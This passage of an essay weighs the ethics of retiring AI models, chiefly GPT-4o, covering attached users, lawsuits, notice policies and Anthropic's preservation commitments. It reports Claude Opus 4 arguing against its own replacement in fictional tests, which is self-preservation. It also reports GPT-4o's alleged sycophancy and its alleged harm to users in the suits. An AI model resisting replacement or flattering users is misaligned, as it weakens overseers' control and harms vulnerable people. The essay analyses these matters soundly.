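OpenAI encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT by offering memory, custom instructions and paid plans with a choice of models, and by making GPT-4o the default for more than a year. Lai describes users who had learned the model's quirks and built workflows around its output. OpenAI saved money by removing the model, but these users lost the benefit of that work.

OpenAI could reply that a subscription buys access to a changing service, not permanent access to one model. That is a fair answer to users who want the model kept forever, but it doesn't address those who want time to find a replacement. A novelist who relies on GPT-4o's dialogue may need only a few months to find another model that suits her. Ana, who talks to her companion Wren every evening, may never find one. Her reliance gives her the same claim to time as the novelist, but it isn't enough to show that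 OpenAI should keep the model running.

Sam Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" also supports users' claim to more time before a model is retired. OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If it had given the three months it promises for specialised models in the API, GPT-4o would have stayed until late April 2026, but it would still have been retired.

Some users also say that GPT-4o helped them. 量子位, citing Forbes, reports that OpenAI's treatment of the model especially upset some autistic users, who had used it to sort out their feelings and put their thoughts into words. Wu cites a study in which Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 18 users of the companion app Replika and found that users could find the relationship rewarding and good for their well-being. If GPT-4o helped someone in a way that no other model does, removing it was more like taking away an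 aid than a form of entertainment.

These reports come from people who chose to keep using a chatbot and to talk about it. People who were worse off may have stopped using it, or may not have recognised the harm. Lai cites a review that found both benefits for well-being and risks such as emotional dependency. A fair test would have randomly assigned long-time users to keep GPT-4o or move to a newer model, then compared how they were doing months later. Only OpenAI could have run that test on the version in ChatGPT.

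Finally, a small group bears most of the loss. Retiring GPT-4o freed computing power that might make ChatGPT slightly faster or cheaper for everyone else. If OpenAI only counts users, 99.9% outweigh 0.1%, but this treats a slightly faster reply as equal to the loss of a confidant. OpenAI can't see how much each person has lost, and if it listened to whoever sounded most upset, it would reward people for sounding upset. It could instead charge the full cost of running GPT-4o and see who paid, but that would shut out people who couldn't afford it and charge the most dependent users a premium.

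### The case for holding firm

The traits that make people attached to a model may also harm some of them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate, and OpenAI had withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users. If users' attachment could protect a model from retirement, the models that inspired the most attachment would be the hardest to remove, whether or not they were good for anyone. A company could then keep a harmful model from being retired by making users more attached to it.

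Defenders of GPT-4o can answer that a risk to some users doesn't justify taking the model away from all of them. OpenAI could have offered it only to adults who accepted the risk. In announcing GPT-4o's retirement, OpenAI also said it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for over-18s, based on "treating adults like adults", and had introduced age prediction in most markets. An adult who prefers talking to GPT-4o might reasonably ask why that principle didn't extend to her choice of model.

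A developer also needs to be able to act before the evidence is complete. OpenAI started withdrawing the flattering version of April 2025 within days of releasing it, before anyone could have measured the harm. If users always had a right to six months' notice, a developer would have to keep serving a model even if it believed the model was dangerous.

Safety concerns justify a power to withdraw models in an emergency, but OpenAI didn't say that GPT-4o was an emergency. It cited low use and better successors. If safety was the real reason, users could fairly ask to see the evidence. Otherwise, OpenAI had no safety reason to hurry. OpenAI's API policy already has an exception for safety, which separates safety withdrawals from other retirements. The same rule in ChatGPT would give attached users time without giving them a veto. But OpenAI would decide what counted as a safety concern, so it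 could use the exception as an excuse unless it also had to publish its reasons.

On balance, attached users have a good claim to advance notice, an explanation and help with the change. Their claim to have a model kept running indefinitely is much weaker, because it would depend on benefits that nobody has measured and could protect harmful models as well as good ones.

### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

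People began suing OpenAI over GPT-4o while subscribers could still choose it. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleged that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his suicide. Seven more suits followed in November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. Four of the seven had died by suicide. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. One of the lawyers, Matthew Bergman, accused the company of designing it to "emotionally entangle users".

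In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco grouped 12 suits into a single proceeding and paused them until a trial judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping, while Raine's father and one other plaintiff opposed it. Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, describes the coordinated cases in its *Case Update* as arising from GPT-4o.

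At least two other suits blame the same model, which brings the number to 14 or more:

- The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges in federal court that the chatbot fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a judge let the case continue alongside a related one in state court.
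- The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, sued in May 2026. They allege that ChatGPT had refused to advise him on drugs until OpenAI launched GPT-4o, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026).

These are all allegations, and neither the order to group the cases nor the April ruling decides whether GPT-4o harmed anyone. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denies responsibility for Raine's death and attributes any harm to his "misuse" of ChatGPT. The law is also unsettled. Product liability traditionally covers products, not services, and OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). But in a case against the companion company Character.AI, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned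 specific design features.

The litigation has since spread well beyond GPT-4o. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed on 14 October 2026, following Florida's in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of false safety claims, but they also say that sycophancy and imitated emotion build dependency. OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and break reminders in response, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*.

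Plaintiffs filed four private suits on the same day, and their lawyers expect the suits to join the San Francisco proceeding. At least one is mostly about models other than GPT-4o. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes conversations between January and April 2026, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February.

Attached users value several of the features that the plaintiffs call defects. In a November 2025 motion, the plaintiffs' lawyers listed a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, replies that affirm the user's emotions, and constant availability. Ana could give almost the same list to explain why she likes talking to Wren. If the courts accept that these features made GPT-4o defective, OpenAI could hardly keep selling it unchanged. If they don't, OpenAI might still think the model is too risky, but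 it would have less support for that view.

The suits are also relevant to the proposal to keep GPT-4o available only to adults. That motion covered eight suits, five of them over deaths. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. A perfect age check would have kept only two of them from using GPT-4o.

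Retiring a model also helps OpenAI defend itself in public. When Nelson's parents sued, a spokesperson said that he had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that was no longer available. OpenAI could not have said this if it had given in to the campaign. The company therefore has a reason to keep refusing the campaign's demands, but this doesn't show that retirement makes users safer.

### What developers offer instead

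Developers have several ways to soften a model's retirement without cancelling it. These differ in what the user keeps and in what the developer can still do.

| Arrangement | What users keep | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The model, until a fixed date | Retire it, and sooner if it is unsafe |
| Temporary legacy access | The model, with no certain end date | Retire it at any time |
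| Style settings in a successor | Some of the old manner | Change or remove the settings |
| Training against emotional reliance | Nothing of the old model | Decide how close later models let users feel |
| Preserving private weights | The chance that the model returns | Decide whether anyone uses it again |
| Continued access after retirement | The model | End the access |
| Publishing the weights | The model, if someone can run it | Close only its own service |

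### Notice and legacy access

OpenAI's minimum notice periods for retiring models in the API are six months for standard models and three months for specialised ones. OpenAI says it may retire preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, and it advises businesses not to depend on them unless they can switch models quickly. People who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT also got about two weeks' notice.

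Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and its five deprecation announcements between February and November 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days. It also lists an earliest retirement date for each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. It calls these dates tentative, but they give people who are not yet attached to a model a rough idea of how long it will last. The dates appear on a page for programmers, so someone who uses Claude only through the app might never see them.

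Notice gives Ana time to save her chats, try other models and say goodbye to Wren. The trials by Kirk and colleagues suggest that a fixed end date may also make her more aware of the loss. If it does, that would be a reason to offer her support during the notice period rather than to remove the model without warning.

These notice periods are company policies. Wu cites a 2026 paper in which Luo and Chen Ying Claude call the withdrawal of a model a form of "dispossession" and argue that existing legal and ethical frameworks don't deal with it adequately. Campaigners in Europe have turned to a general consumer law, the directive on digital content and services. Elsewhere, legal pressure often pushes developers to restrict or remove models. China's rules of July 2026 led companies to disable human-like agents, and plaintiffs in the American suits seek damages, penalties and stronger safeguards.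 A developer that keeps a model its users love may therefore take on more legal risk than one that retires it.

Temporary legacy access, which OpenAI offered for GPT-4o from August 2025, gives users more than advance notice does, because they keep the model and don't have to prepare for a particular date. But people find it hard to plan when they don't know how long access will last, and some will think the developer has changed its mind. New users can also become attached in the meantime. OpenAI let any Plus subscriber choose GPT-4o, so it may have increased the number of users it later disappointed. Luka avoided this with Replika in 2023 by offering the older version only to people who already had a companion.

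### Style settings and training against reliance

OpenAI's controls for warmth and enthusiasm can preserve some of a model's traits but not the model itself, so they do more for people who liked GPT-4o's style than for people attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI also sets the maximum warmth users can choose.

At the same time, OpenAI has been trying to make users less dependent on its models. According to Wu, it named a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If the company's own assessment is right, fewer people will become attached to later models and suffer when those are retired. The reduction doesn't help people who are already attached, and it could make the change harder for them, because they lose a model they felt close to and get one that feels more distant.

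OpenAI's two policies may conflict, because a user who turns up the warmth could bring back some of the closeness that the training was supposed to reduce. The policies would conflict less if a developer could separate warmth from dependence. Kirk and colleagues found that enjoyment and attachment can diverge, so a developer could measure both and aim for a model that people enjoy talking to and don't mind leaving.

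Training models to discourage reliance also affects how much say users have. People who aren't attached to a model are less likely to fight for it, so a developer that succeeds will face fewer protests like the one in August 2025. That is convenient for the developer and may also be good for users. The training also counteracts the way attachment selects for certain models, because each new model is less likely than the last to have the traits that users become attached to.

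### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) lists the loss to attached users as one of four costs of retiring a model. It says that each Claude model has a "unique character" and that some people find a particular one especially useful or compelling even when newer models are more capable. It also lists researchers' loss of access to old models as a cost.

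The other two downsides concern the models themselves. In fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, especially by a model that didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the test left it no other option, it sometimes behaved in ways that Anthropic found concerning. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirements will give models less reason to resist. Its most speculative concern, known as model welfare, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

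In response, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of models it releases or uses heavily inside the company. It also promised to interview each model before retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences the model expresses about future models. It did not promise to act on those preferences.

Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's replies about its own retirement were mostly neutral, but they included a request for more support for people who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then published a support page for users moving between models, a modest concession to attachment that it made without a public fight.

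If a model's weights are preserved, Ana can hope to talk to it again, but she can't talk to it now. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's promises as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but said much work remained to find practical ways of keeping old models accessible.

Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 after 189 days' notice. It kept the model available to all paying users of its app and offered it on request through the API. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, after the model expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts outside conversations with users. Anthropic reviews the newsletter's essays before posting them but doesn't edit them. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* calls the continued access an exception, since retired Claude models normally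 become unavailable to the public.

Anthropic says it chose Opus 3 because the model was interesting to study and "beloved by many users" inside and outside the company, so attachment seems to have influenced the decision. It is less clear that users overrode Anthropic. The company softened the retirement after announcing it in June 2025, but it describes no protest that changed its mind, and it also cites research and the model's own preferences. Anthropic also thought highly of the model, which it describes as its most aligned at the time of release. OpenAI would have found it harder to justify the same treatment for GPT-4o, because it had acknowledged that model's problems with flattery.

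Anthropic has not promised to do this for other models, and again cites the cost of serving each one. In the comments on a LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, one reader questioned the cost argument because OpenAI had around 100 models in its API. This suggests that a large company can afford to keep many more than one model available, though it doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about how costs grow. Another reader suggested that Anthropic restart its old models from time to time, and a third thought this would cost little, since most of the expense comes from serving millions of people. Ana might accept having Wren for one weekend a month if she otherwise couldn't have Wren at all.

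### Why publishing the weights is different

Under all the other arrangements, the developer can still end access to the model. For example, Anthropic can withdraw Opus 3 from its app next year if it finds a problem or needs the chips. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they sell on their platforms, but Anthropic is still dealing with a few known companies.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files, and the developer can't find every copy. It can close its own service, but it can no longer retire the model. A licence could forbid some uses, as the petition for a non-commercial research licence proposed, but it wouldn't delete anyone's files.

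A developer that publishes a model also loses its means of making that model safer. OpenAI could change GPT-4o's system prompt or route sensitive messages to other models because every conversation passed through its servers. Someone running a published copy could leave out all these protections or train the model further to be more flattering.

Many campaigners would see this loss of control as the main benefit. Nobody could replace GPT-4o mid-conversation or retire it with fifteen days' notice. Ana would probably still need a company to run the model, and that company could close, as Soulmate did. But another company could offer the same model, so her relationship with Wren would no longer depend on any one firm's plans. The original model would also preserve Wren more faithfully than the substitutes that users build from saved chats.

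If OpenAI published the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and later evidence showed that the model was dangerous for some people, OpenAI could warn them and stop distributing the files, but it couldn't turn off the copies. OpenAI accepted this loss of control when it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. However, it released those models openly from the start, and GPT-4o is the subject of lawsuits over deaths. OpenAI could instead give researchers access on request, as Anthropic does with Opus 3, and keep the ability to end that access.
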